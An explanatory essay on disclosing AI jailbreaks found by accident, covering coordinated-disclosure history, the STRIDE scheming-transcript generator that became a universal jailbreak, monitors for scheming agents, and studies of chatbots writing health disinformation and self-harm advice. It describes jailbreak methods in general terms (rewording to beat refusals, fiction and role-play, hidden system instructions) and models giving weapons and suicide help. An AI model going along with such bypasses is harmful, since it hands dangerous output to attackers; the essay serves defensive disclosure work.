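# Reporting AI safeguard bypasses found by accident in non-security research

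## What counts as a safeguard bypass, and how software flaws are disclosed

Developers of commercial AI models add safeguards, meaning anything that stops a model from giving harmful output, such as training it to refuse or filtering requests and answers. A safeguard bypass is any way of getting output that the developer tried to block, whether by prompting or by further training. Many people who find bypasses go looking for them. Others come across one while building a dataset or running an experiment on something else, and then have to decide whom to tell, when, in how much detail, and what they may still publish.

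In a hypothetical case, a linguist is building a dataset for a hate-speech detector in a language with few labelled examples. She needs several thousand hateful sentences and asks commercial models to write them. The models mostly refuse, so she rewords her prompt until they comply. A month later, a student reuses the prompt for another project and notices that it makes models from three companies answer dangerous questions about weapons that they normally refuse. The linguist's paper is due in three weeks, and the prompt is in both its appendix and the code she has promised to release.

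### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers usually combine several safeguards. In refusal training, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and reward it for declining similar requests, so the tendency to refuse is in the model's parameters. They may also add classifiers, which are separate and often smaller models that sort text into allowed and disallowed. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer and can cut it off partway. Automated systems and staff also monitor traffic for patterns of misuse, but this is slower, and the company may ban an account days after the misuse.

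These layers can fail separately. A company may run a strict output classifier for biological weapons but none for hate speech. A prompt that defeats refusal training would then produce hate speech, while the classifier would still block content about biological weapons. People who run an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on their own machine can leave out the classifiers, so only the refusal training remains. Monitoring also affects researchers, because an account that requests four thousand hateful sentences looks much the same whether its holder is studying hate speech or spreading it.

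A jailbreak is a safeguard bypass that works by prompting alone. A narrow jailbreak gets answers to one kind of request, but it can still be serious if that kind is dangerous enough. A universal jailbreak is one prompt pattern that works for many different harmful requests, and it may also work on several companies' models, as the linguist's did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

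### Discovery by accident

An incidental discovery is a bypass that turns up during research whose main aim was not to test security. The finding is equally dangerous whatever the researcher's aim, since an attacker could use the linguist's prompt just as well if a security professional had written it. But the aim does predict how prepared the finder is.

Security researchers generally think about disclosure before they start testing. They know where to send a report, and they allow for a period of silence before publication. The linguist has a conference deadline and has not allowed for such a period. She also has no training in disclosure and no contact at any of the three companies. Good practice in her field is to publish prompts, code and data so that others can repeat the work, which conflicts with staying silent. If her code is in a public repository, she may already have disclosed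 the method.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety, write that they have had to contact staff at AI companies personally to draw attention to findings, and that the wider research community lacks this option. They also point out that probing for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections may not clearly apply. Reporting a bypass may therefore mean admitting to a policy violation.

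She could hardly have avoided harmful text. A hate-speech detector learns from labelled examples of hateful and harmless sentences. Real posts are scarce in smaller languages, they identify real people, and platforms restrict copying, so researchers generate text to fill the gap. Misinformation researchers need false articles to test whether readers or software can tell them from true ones. Researchers who study misbehaviour by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) need records of agents deceiving users or sabotaging tasks to measure how often a monitor catches such conduct. A harmful corpus is a collection of harmful text or attack prompts that researchers produce or gather for such purposes.

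A safeguard has little information about a user's purpose, so a request for hateful sentences looks the same from a linguist as from a troll. When the model refuses, the researcher rewords the request, keeps the version that draws the fewest refusals, and rewords it again. This is ordinary prompt-writing, but the researcher is also unintentionally searching for a jailbreak.

Not every success in that search counts as a bypass. If a developer permits generating hateful text to train detectors, getting a model to write it for that purpose doesn't bypass a safeguard. In the linguist's project, the weapons answers are the clear bypass and the part she has to report.

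### Coordinated disclosure in software

Computer security has a settled procedure for this situation, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the affected developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such reports since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the stages as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies, gives more detailed advice for companies.

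Suppose an engineer finds that a malformed message lets an outsider run commands on a mail server. She looks up the maker's vulnerability disclosure programme, its published rules and channel for outsiders to report flaws. A programme that pays for accepted reports is called a bug bounty. She checks that the mail server is in scope, meaning the rules cover it and the company will assess her report. Then she privately sends the company a summary of the flaw and the smallest demonstration that proves it.

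The company should acknowledge the report quickly; CISA gives two to three business days as an example. The agency also advises keeping reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. Next, the company's analysts confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is and prepare a fix. CISA recommends letting the finder check that the fix works and searching the product for other flaws of the same type.

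All this happens under an embargo, an agreed period in which the finding stays secret. The embargo ends with a public advisory, which describes the flaw, its severity and what users should do, and often credits the finder. Users then install the update.

The CISA guide also recommends safe harbour, a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. In its sample wording, the company agrees to treat research within the rules as authorised and to take no legal action over it. The guide warns companies against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against assuming that a long embargo is safe, since attackers may find the flaw independently.

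This procedure came out of a long dispute. In December 1988 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon to serve research users of the early internet. Its coordination centre became a clearinghouse, an independent body that receives reports, grades them and passes them to every affected developer. At first it published a flaw only once a fix existed. Vendors had no deadline, so they could take as long as they liked, and some threatened to sue if the centre published anything about their products.

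In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list that published software flaws regardless of how the vendor responded. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, held that secrecy protected vendors more than users. Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), wrote that the case for secrecy depends on the assumptions that hackers cannot find flaws by themselves and that companies will spend money fixing flaws the public doesn't know about. Opponents answered that, until a fix exists, the details help unskilled attackers much more than they help users.

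In October 2000, CERT/CC's vulnerability team leader announced on Bugtraq that the centre would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a fix. Hernan's *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allowed exceptions for active attacks and for especially serious or trivial threats. Government Technology reported at the time that the centre would continue to withhold exploits, the working code that shows how to use a flaw. The 45-day rule still stands. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* justifies it on the grounds that people who see no responsible way to publish often feel forced to go public to coerce the vendor.

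Embargoes on software flaws are getting shorter. Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, had allowed vendors 90 days for a fix and up to 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a single limit of 90 days from report to publication, whether or not the flaw is fixed. This limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, cuts the company's own 90-day limit to 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic reports in other people's software, not jailbreaks of its own models.

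Both give the same reason, which is that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the flaw during the embargo. This argument probably also applies to jailbreaks found by accident, because people looking for jailbreaks may well already have a prompt that a linguist found without trying.

### Where the analogy with software strains

The linguist could follow the engineer's steps, but she may not be sure that what she found is a vulnerability. Under the definition used by CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, a vulnerability is something attackers can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A model that explains how to build a weapon may not harm any of these. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's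 design.

Then the company tries to reproduce the bypass. One demonstration can show the mail server's flaw, but a model may answer a dangerous request on one run and refuse it on the next. Cattell and colleagues note that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that a report often has to meet a statistical standard. In their example of a spam filter, the vendor learns little from one missed email but a lot from an easy, repeatable way round the filter. Some outputs are so unacceptable that a single instance is enough.

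Variation also makes a fix hard to confirm. Suppose the linguist's prompt works on one try in ten, and each try is independent. If the company changes nothing and she tries the prompt ten times, there is about a 35% chance that the model will refuse every time (0.9 to the tenth power). She would need 29 straight refusals to bring that chance below 5%. The company may also have replaced the model without notice, and users of hosted models often cannot see which version they have. A useful report therefore gives the date, the model name, the settings, and the number of successes out of the number of tries.

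What counts as a fix is less clear for AI than for software. CERT/CC acknowledges in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* that it is not always clear what "fixing" means for AI, and Cattell and colleagues note that a fix may require retraining the model or changing its architecture. Research on partial fixes is discouraging. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round all thirteen published defences they tested, although nearly all had already been tested against attacks designed to defeat them.

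Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. These views are compatible if "fixed" means that a known pattern and its close variants stop working. Even such a limited fix is useful for hosted models, since the developer can change the filter for every user at once without anyone installing anything, though existing copies of an open-weight model stay unchanged.

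When products share a weakness, it can be unclear whom to tell. CERT/CC faced this problem early, with a weakness that affected every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. The inventors of the method could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* concludes that the usual approach, in which one vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit some AI flaws.

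The linguist knows of three affected companies. If she tells only one and it publishes a fix, people could try the same prompt on the other two companies' models. Telling all three protects more people, but each additional company she tells could leak the prompt. She also doesn't know whether a fourth company's model is affected.

Finally, the severity of a bypass depends on whether the same material is available elsewhere. An attacker who breaks into a hospital's mail server gets that hospital's mail, and the loss is the same whether or not other servers have flaws. But a jailbreak that gets hateful sentences from a commercial model adds little harm if a freely downloadable model writes them on request. A jailbreak that gets detailed help with a weapon could add a great deal, unless a textbook already contains that help. The linguist can judge the case of hateful sentences, but she is probably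 not competent to judge the weapons case, and testing it would mean generating more of the dangerous material.

### Method, output and tool

Disclosure usually means releasing some of the information rather than all or none of it. In *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* CERT/CC asks how much to release, to whom and when. For a bypass found by accident, the answers depend on whether the researcher is releasing the method, the generated output, or the tool or dataset.

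The method is the prompt pattern or training procedure that defeats the safeguard. The developer needs it in full, because a vague account gives its engineers nothing to test. The method is less useful to an attacker once affected developers have blocked it, so it makes sense to embargo it until then. Even before a fix, a researcher may be able to say publicly that a bypass exists without describing the method, much as CERT/CC published flaws but withheld exploits.

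The output, meaning the text the model produced, is no safer after the developer blocks the prompt. Instructions for a weapon remain usable, and a slur remains offensive. An embargo therefore does not resolve whether to publish the output. The developer may need only a few samples, perhaps with the dangerous details removed, to confirm that the safeguard failed.

The tool or dataset is what the researcher set out to build, and it can contain the other two. The linguist's code contains her prompt. If her dataset records the prompt beside each sentence, everyone who downloads it also gets the jailbreak. She could remove the prompt from the code and the dataset and still share the hateful sentences through a gated release, which gives data only to people who identify themselves and accept conditions. She can leave out the weapons answers, which serve no purpose in a hate-speech dataset.

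## A synthetic-data tool that turned into a universal jailbreak, 2025–2026

In August 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper was building monitors for AI agents at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit. The monitors were language models that read a record of an agent's actions and scored how suspicious those actions looked. He wanted to catch scheming, in which an agent pursues a goal people did not give it and deceives them about its actions.

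Models rarely scheme unprompted, so researchers have few real transcripts of scheming to tune a monitor on. Barton-Cooper built STRIDE, a program that has models invent transcripts. One model writes a complete transcript of an agent at work, a second judges whether it looks real, and the first rewrites it until it passes, usually within three or four rounds. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 of these transcripts, half with a scheming agent and half with an honest one, to choose instructions for monitors. It then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. The monitor picked using STRIDE data scored 0.866, on a measure where guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Other teams working on monitors would have had good reason to want the code.

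Safeguards affected the project's choice of models from the start. The team chose a commercial model to generate the scheming transcripts partly because it seldom refused to write them. Later they wanted to fine-tune other commercial models on the transcripts, but the companies' content screening rejected the data, so they used an open-weight model for that experiment.

### From research prompt to jailbreak

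Barton-Cooper had planned to release the code, including the prompt that gets the generator to depict misconduct. On 9 September 2025 he began to wonder what a malicious person could do with that prompt. That afternoon he pasted it into an ordinary chat window and started changing it. After two or three hours he had a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. Over about three more days he confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time, without being adjusted for each. It combined methods from the published literature into one prompt that could carry almost any harmful request. He had put the relevant features into STRIDE to make the transcripts come out properly.

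### Telling the developers

He began reporting the flaw that same month. No single body would pass a report to every affected company, so he approached them separately, through official channels where they existed and through informal ones. He gave the full prompt to the affected developers he could reach and offered it to any others that contacted him. The official channels had different rules, and some had confidentiality terms that could have stopped him from warning other companies about the same prompt. He and Gleave also tried the feedback options in Google's product, but these had no place to describe a method.

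In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at the address its bounty programme gives for problems with model behaviour. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the report contained screenshots of several seriously harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply and could not tell whether anyone at xAI had read the report, whereas an engineer who reports a flaw in a mail server can at least expect a person to confirm that it has reached the right team.

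By the time he went public, some developers had fixed the flaw and others had kept releasing new models without fixing it. He doesn't list which developers did which, but his later tests offer some evidence. Anthropic's newer models gave no fully harmful answers to the prompt, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gave no clear one. SpaceXAI's models resisted it much better than they had in autumn 2025. He thinks the company may have acted on this particular jailbreak, but he has no confirmation.

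A model's resistance to a jailbreak doesn't prove that a report worked, either. Barton-Cooper attributes Anthropic's results to better training and separate classifiers, which would probably also stop jailbreaks that nobody had reported. So he could see that a model had become safer, but not whether his report had helped. Knowing this would have helped him judge how much to publish and when.

His public account links to the essay with Gleave dated 3 August 2026, so it appeared no earlier than that date, about eleven months after the discovery. Counted from the end of September 2025, CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have expired in mid-November and Project Zero's 90-day deadline at the end of December. Without such a deadline, a finder has to choose the publication date alone, and has nobody to negotiate with if the company never answers.

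The monitoring paper came out during this period, in March 2026. In its impact statement, Storf and colleagues say they are withholding the synthetic transcripts because they could help people study how to evade monitors. They share them selectively with AI safety researchers who need them to build on the work. The paper describes how STRIDE works but prints only shortened extracts of its main prompts. The impact statement does not mention the jailbreak. The omission was consistent with giving developers time to fix it, but it also meant that the statement gave no warning to any team building a similar generator that spring.

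### What he published and what he withheld

The public account omits the jailbreak prompt and any explanation of how its parts fit together, but it includes the general kinds of method involved, the success rates for each model and some redacted excerpts of answers. Barton-Cooper also tested which parts of the prompt mattered by removing them one at a time. In the public version, he numbers those parts instead of naming them. AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and affected developers can request the unredacted report by giving their name, organisation and intended use, but he does not promise to grant every request.

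He gives several reasons for publishing this much. Every method in the prompt was already in the literature, and he withheld the prompt itself, which he considers the main danger. He had first contacted the developers he could find a way to reach. He also thought defenders could use the results and the public should know that such prompts still worked on current models.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because his own central finding is that models can resist known methods one at a time and still fail when someone combines them. A list of the right methods therefore gives an attacker some information even if each method is public, though it is hard to say how much. Barton-Cooper found some precedent for his level of detail in the universal jailbreak results that FAR.AI, the research organisation Gleave leads, had already published.

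He was openly unsure about the choice, and worried that a malicious reader might reconstruct something similar from what he had written. He also recognised that publishing results for named models pushes developers to improve but shows attackers where to try first. He could have named only the models that resisted the prompt and given a combined figure for the rest, which would have helped attackers less but also eased the pressure on the companies that had left the flaw in place.

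The excerpts raise a separate problem, because fixing the jailbreak does not make published output safer. Barton-Cooper removed quantities, procedures and technical details from the weapons answers, leaving little beyond their openings and headings. He also included screenshots, under a content warning, of a model encouraging a simulated user towards suicide. The excerpts make it harder to dismiss the finding as a scoring error, but an expert's opinion can do the same without reproducing any of the text. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the biological answers and judged that they were sometimes incomplete or wrong but contained extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects. This judgement is a better guide to severity than an excerpt with the important parts removed, and few researchers outside biology could have made it.

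Barton-Cooper thinks something is missing when an independent researcher has to make these decisions. In an earlier online comment about how AI companies could share safety research without spreading knowledge of how to make models more capable, he wondered whether a trusted intermediary could help judge which details are safe to share. The clearinghouse he and Gleave now propose would do part of that job.

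### How much testing a report needs

The discovery counts as incidental because it came out of research on monitors. But STRIDE's ordinary operation had not revealed a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper had to become suspicious of the prompt, alter it and try it on requests that models should refuse. Once he pasted it into the chat window, he was deliberately testing security, though for a defensive reason. He went from monitor research to security testing in one afternoon, and only his intention distinguished the two. A company looking at his account would have seen only a user trying to get forbidden answers.

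The early tests were clearly useful. After succeeding on one model, he knew not to release the code, and over the next three days he learned that he needed to warn more than one company.

He later ran a much larger evaluation, testing 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks on 23 models from seven developers. Many of the models were released after his first reports. He tested most of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. In total, an automated judge rated the answers fully harmful in about 3,000 of some 7,500 attempts with the jailbreak. He also tried, less systematically, a variant that turned a model against its user.

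A first report needs far less than this. If a jailbreak works on at least 80% of attempts, ten attempts will produce five or more successes over 99% of the time, which is enough to show a developer that the problem is real. The developer can then run the other few hundred tests itself, keeping any dangerous text from them inside the company. A researcher who stops at ten also breaks fewer usage rules and has less harmful material to store.

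Larger tests make more sense later on. Barton-Cooper had to retest to learn that some new models still had the flaw, and small samples miss rare failures. If a prompt works on 3% of attempts, a tester needs about 100 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Stronger evidence may also be the only way to get the attention of a company that has ignored a first report. The variant aimed at users is harder to justify as part of reporting the original flaw. It showed that the same prompt could cause a different kind of harm, but a brief demonstration was enough to show this.

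It would therefore be reasonable to test a little, report, and test further only to check a fix or to press a company that has not replied. The 3,000 harmful answers were also meant to show policymakers how protection differed between developers. That is a legitimate aim, but it belongs to a security study, and a researcher who takes it on should plan the work as one. That includes deciding beforehand where to keep the answers, who may read them and when to delete them.

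### If the code had gone out

If Barton-Cooper had released STRIDE without looking at it again, the generator prompt would have been in a public repository, where a few hours' work could have turned it into a universal jailbreak. He could have deleted it once somebody noticed, but not the copies others had already downloaded. The developers would have had no private warning and no time to prepare a fix before the prompt became public.

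It is less clear how much harm would have followed. Barton-Cooper needed two or three hours, but he had built the tool himself. A stranger would first have had to realise that software for training monitors contained anything useful to an attacker, and the tool might have gone unnoticed for months. STRIDE would also have added little for skilled attackers, who had other options. Someone else independently built a similar jailbreak and published it not long after Barton-Cooper made his, and FAR.AI's results suggest that many more could be found. The greater danger would have come after a skilled attacker had adapted the prompt and posted the result, because using a finished jailbreak takes no technical skill.

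Supporters of full disclosure might answer that publication would have forced developers to act. This objection has some merit, since private reporting left some models unfixed for most of a year. But an accidental release is a poor way to apply pressure, because the developers might not have known that it contained the prompt, so attackers could have found it first.

Withholding the code also kept other researchers from simply running STRIDE and improving on it, though the loss seems to have been moderate. Other researchers have found further uses for STRIDE transcripts, and the UK's AI Security Institute has built similar pipelines and used them to evaluate advanced models before release. Capable teams can evidently build such a generator without STRIDE's code. This also limits how much protection secrecy can give, because anyone who builds one may end up with a prompt that is just as easy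 to misuse.

### Checking research tools before release

Barton-Cooper advises safety researchers to consider, before publishing a tool, how it could be misused. His advice covers data generators, evaluation software and prompts that test models for weaknesses. If researchers designed a tool to bring out bad behaviour in a controlled setting, he says they should ask how many changes would turn it into a working jailbreak. The advice applies equally to a linguist whose prompt generates hateful sentences, even if she doesn't consider her work safety research.

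STRIDE's first check took an afternoon, which almost any team can spare, but the person who ran it knew the prompt thoroughly and had the skill to alter it. A small group without that experience might spend the same afternoon, fail to find a bypass, and conclude that its tool was safe. A failed attempt is weak evidence of safety, especially when a beginner makes it. A better check would need an outside specialist, whom a small project may not know or be able to pay.

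Checking can also put the project at risk. It means asking a commercial model for things its developer forbids, and if the company closes a student's account, the student may lose access to the model the whole study depends on. If the check finds a flaw, the team has to report it to several companies, which may not reply, while its own paper waits. Barton-Cooper was still dealing with the consequences of his afternoon almost a year later. The present arrangements therefore give small teams a reason not to check.

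The effort should therefore depend on the tool. A generator that requests only text a model writes without refusing probably needs no special check. If a team repeatedly reworded a generator's prompt to overcome refusals, the prompt deserves a closer look, because the rewording may have produced a bypass that works outside the project. A team without the skill or permission to test such a prompt can leave it out of the public code and share it with other researchers on request. This makes the work harder to repeat, but it takes almost no time and breaks no usage rules.

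A project can release some of its materials and restrict others. Storf and colleagues limited access to their scheming transcripts to selected researchers but published several of their best monitor prompts in full, so other teams could use the monitors without the material used to choose them.

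## Health researchers who reported chatbot disinformation to developers

Barton-Cooper could see that some models had become safer after he reported his jailbreak, but he couldn't tell whether his reports had contributed. Two years earlier, a group of medical researchers had tried to measure the effect of such reports. In *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) tested how readily chatbots would write false health articles, reported the results to the companies, and repeated the test twelve weeks later.

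Most of the group worked at Flinders University in Adelaide, and their concern was public health. They set out to test safeguards, so their findings were not accidental. But the researchers came from outside computer security and used the contact channels on the companies' websites, as a linguist who found a bypass by accident would probably have to.

### The first test, September 2023

The team tested five chatbots. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google's Bard ran on PaLM 2. The researchers reached Anthropic's Claude 2 through Poe, a website that offers several companies' models, and Meta's Llama 2 through HuggingChat, a chat site for open-weight models.

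The researchers asked chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. The posts had to look scientific and include testimonials from patients and doctors. The researchers sent each chatbot 40 requests, 20 on each topic, for posts aimed at four audiences, including parents and people recently diagnosed with cancer.

Three of the chatbots nearly always complied, though the researchers used no jailbreak. ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts, Bard wrote 37 and Llama 2 wrote 36, for a total of 113 posts and more than 40,000 words. Bard wrote its posts in 23 minutes. Copilot and Claude refused all 80 direct requests, and then another 160 that used two common jailbreaking techniques, fiction and role-play.

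It is doubtful whether the 113 posts involved a safeguard bypass, because the researchers found no public document stating what each company meant to block. ChatGPT added a disclaimer to 37 of its 40 posts, saying that the content was fictional or that readers should check it with a doctor. OpenAI may have preferred a warning to a refusal, but the disclaimer came after the references, where anyone could delete it.

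### The reports and the retest

Every company's website offered some way to report worrying output, but none had a public list of earlier reports or fixes. The team sent each developer a standard message with the prompts and the resulting text, and asked for confirmation of receipt. It wrote again after seven days if it had heard nothing, and recorded all replies at the end of four weeks.

The developers of the three chatbots that had written disinformation never confirmed receipt of the researchers' reports. Anthropic and Poe did, but the press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group's *Effective processes for reporting and responding to safeguard vulnerabilities are also lacking*, omits their replies and describes the reports as unacknowledged. The replies showed that somebody at Anthropic and Poe was reading such messages. But Claude had refused every request, so neither company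 had anything to fix, and their replies are weak evidence of how they would have handled a real flaw.

In December 2023 the researchers sent each chatbot five requests per topic. By then Google had replaced PaLM 2 with the newer Gemini Pro. Bard and HuggingChat still wrote the posts on direct request, while ChatGPT now wrote them only with jailbreaking. Claude still refused, but Copilot, which had refused everything in September, now wrote the posts without jailbreaking.

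According to the press release, these results suggested that safeguards had not improved, which is a little unfair to OpenAI. ChatGPT had complied 40 times out of 40 in September, so its refusals in December were probably not due to chance. Menz and colleagues' summary figure does not show this change. It is a refusal rate of 7 in 150 for the three weak chatbots across both rounds, but all seven refusals came from September. The December count therefore seems to treat ChatGPT's jailbroken posts as ordinary successes.

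The retest was also too small to detect a modest improvement. Ten successes are good evidence against a thorough fix, but a chatbot that had started refusing a quarter of such requests would still have about a 6% chance of complying with all ten.

Even so, the study is rare evidence on whether disclosure works. Researchers who report a bypass usually publish only that they told the developer. In this study, the researchers included the wording of the report, the follow-up and the retest in their method, so readers can compare responses to the same requests before and after disclosure. The study's results also include the companies' lack of response.

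The team also identified which company's safeguard caused some of the refusals. Claude 2 refused in similar ways through Poe and on Anthropic's own website, while Llama 2 wrote disinformation through Poe, so the refusals came from Claude rather than Poe. ChatGPT and Copilot behaved differently in September although both ran GPT-4, which suggests that Microsoft had added its own safeguard. Reporting a GPT-4 flaw only to OpenAI might therefore not have helped Copilot's users.

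The study had no comparison group of unreported flaws. Copilot's behaviour changed completely for the worse in twelve weeks, although the first test had found no failure for Microsoft to fix. OpenAI's improvement may likewise have had nothing to do with the report.

A stronger design would test six topics, reporting three immediately and the other three after the retest. If the topics reported first improved more, the reports would probably be the cause. The team added three topics in December, including the claim that vaccines cause autism, but had no September results to compare them with. Delaying a report by twelve weeks might be tolerable for false claims about sunscreen that already circulate online, but it would be much harder to justify for instructions that could kill someone.

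The researchers published their prompts, including the jailbreaking prompts, in a supplementary file. They printed sample titles and passages from the posts and offered the full set to qualified researchers and policymakers on request. Publishing the prompts in March 2024, when there was no sign of a fix, probably did little damage, because anyone who wanted a false article about sunscreen could have got one by asking a chatbot for it.

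### Why a chatbot may stay the same after a report

The lack of response led Menz and colleagues to question the developers' commitment to fixing such problems. They may be right, but a chatbot can remain unchanged for other reasons. The report may never have reached anyone who could act on it, the company may have read it and decided that the behaviour was acceptable, or the company may have been working on a fix that was not ready.

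The results on other topics are relevant to the second explanation. In December, Bard refused to write that vaccines cause autism or that hydroxychloroquine cures covid-19, even when the researchers tried to jailbreak it, but it still wrote the sunscreen posts. Its safeguards evidently covered some notorious false claims. Google may have considered sunscreen less important or not thought of it.

The companies may also have been working on a slow fix. They had at most 84 days, longer than CERT/CC's 45-day limit but within the 90 days Project Zero allowed software vendors. Retraining a model can take longer than that. However, Copilot's refusals in September suggest that a company could block these posts without retraining GPT-4, so OpenAI could probably have added a temporary filter sooner.

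A later study makes slowness a less likely explanation for some companies. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) returned to the 2023 test in late November 2025. The team, which included several of the original researchers, sent 90 prompts on six topics to each of six chatbots, of which 30 were direct requests and 60 were indirect ones using fiction or role-play. The table shows how many requests produced disinformation.

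| Chatbot | September 2023, direct | December 2023, original topics | November 2025, direct | November 2025, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 of 40 | Only with jailbreaking | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Bard, later Gemini | 37 of 40 | On direct request | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Llama (HuggingChat, then Meta AI) | 36 of 40 | On direct request | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
| Copilot | 0 of 40 | On direct request | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
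| Claude | 0 of 40 | Refused | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Grok | Not tested | Not tested | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

The columns are not fully comparable. The 2023 test covered two topics and the 2025 test covered six. The scoring also changed, because in 2025 the researchers did not count a post as disinformation if it carried a clear disclaimer that the content was inaccurate. Under that rule, many of ChatGPT's 40 posts from 2023 might not have counted. ChatGPT still seems to have improved, since Modi and colleagues report that it consistently refused in 2025, but the drop from 40 to 0 probably overstates the improvement.

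By November 2025 the original prompts had been public in a leading medical journal for 20 months, so Microsoft and Meta had had ample time to find and block them. Copilot was also vulnerable to prompts other than this team's. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a clinical evaluation that also tested disinformation, Copilot refused only 15 of 50 requests, and DeepSeek's models refused almost none.

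For these companies, low priority seems a better explanation than slow engineering. They may instead have deliberately allowed the posts, but Copilot and Meta AI each complied with direct requests only about half the time. A decision either to allow or to block such posts would presumably have produced more consistent results.

A useful retest needs some new wording as well as the old. Gemini refused every direct request, so a researcher who had only repeated the 2023 wording would have concluded that the problem was completely fixed. But it wrote disinformation in 58 of 60 attempts when asked indirectly. Because the prompts were public, a developer could also have trained a model to refuse those exact requests without making it much safer.

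### A study with no recorded report

In June 2025, several of the same researchers had published *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz et al., 2025), a study of a different route to health disinformation. Businesses can build their own chatbots on a commercial model through its API, the interface that other software uses to access the model. They give the model standing instructions that their customers never see. Modi, Menz and colleagues used such instructions to tell five models to answer health questions falsely and in an authoritative scientific tone.

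The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and xAI's Grok Beta. The researchers asked each model ten questions, twice each. Claude gave disinformation in 8 of its 20 answers and the other four models did so in all 20 of theirs, for a total of 88 out of 100. Ashley Hopkins, the senior researcher, stressed that these results did not reflect how the models normally behave.

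The team also tried OpenAI's GPT Store, where the public can share customised versions of ChatGPT. According to the University of South Australia (2025), the researchers built a working disinformation chatbot there and found public ones already giving false health information. RT Magazine's *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation* puts the rate of false information from those public chatbots at 97%. The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?* reports that the researchers kept their own prototype hidden and later deleted it.

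Neither the study's abstract nor the university's announcement mentions a report to the developers. The developers' recorded replies were to journalists. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude to handle medical claims carefully and to refuse requests for misinformation, according to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025). Google had no immediate comment, and Meta, xAI and OpenAI did not respond. A press enquiry is a poor substitute for a report, because a press officer can answer it without any engineer seeing the evidence.

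The instructions amounted to a plain order to give wrong answers convincingly, so withholding them would have protected few people. A private report would have been most useful for the public chatbots in the GPT Store, because they were already available to ordinary users and OpenAI could have removed each one as soon as it knew the name. The researchers could have made such a report without losing any publishable results.

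The study also shows why a report should name the product and explain how the researchers accessed the model. Claude resisted every request in the chatbot tests of 2023 and November 2025, but gave false answers in 40% of cases through the API. The tests used different versions and tasks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the API. Still, a company that checked a report only in its consumer app might miss the problem.

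### Self-harm requests

A study of self-harm requests had a more accidental start. Annika Schoene, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, was trying out ChatGPT when she asked it directly about suicide, according to *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025), a Los Angeles Times report carried in The Star. ChatGPT gave her a crisis line. She then gave the request a harmless-sounding purpose in the same conversation, and within minutes it produced detailed instructions.

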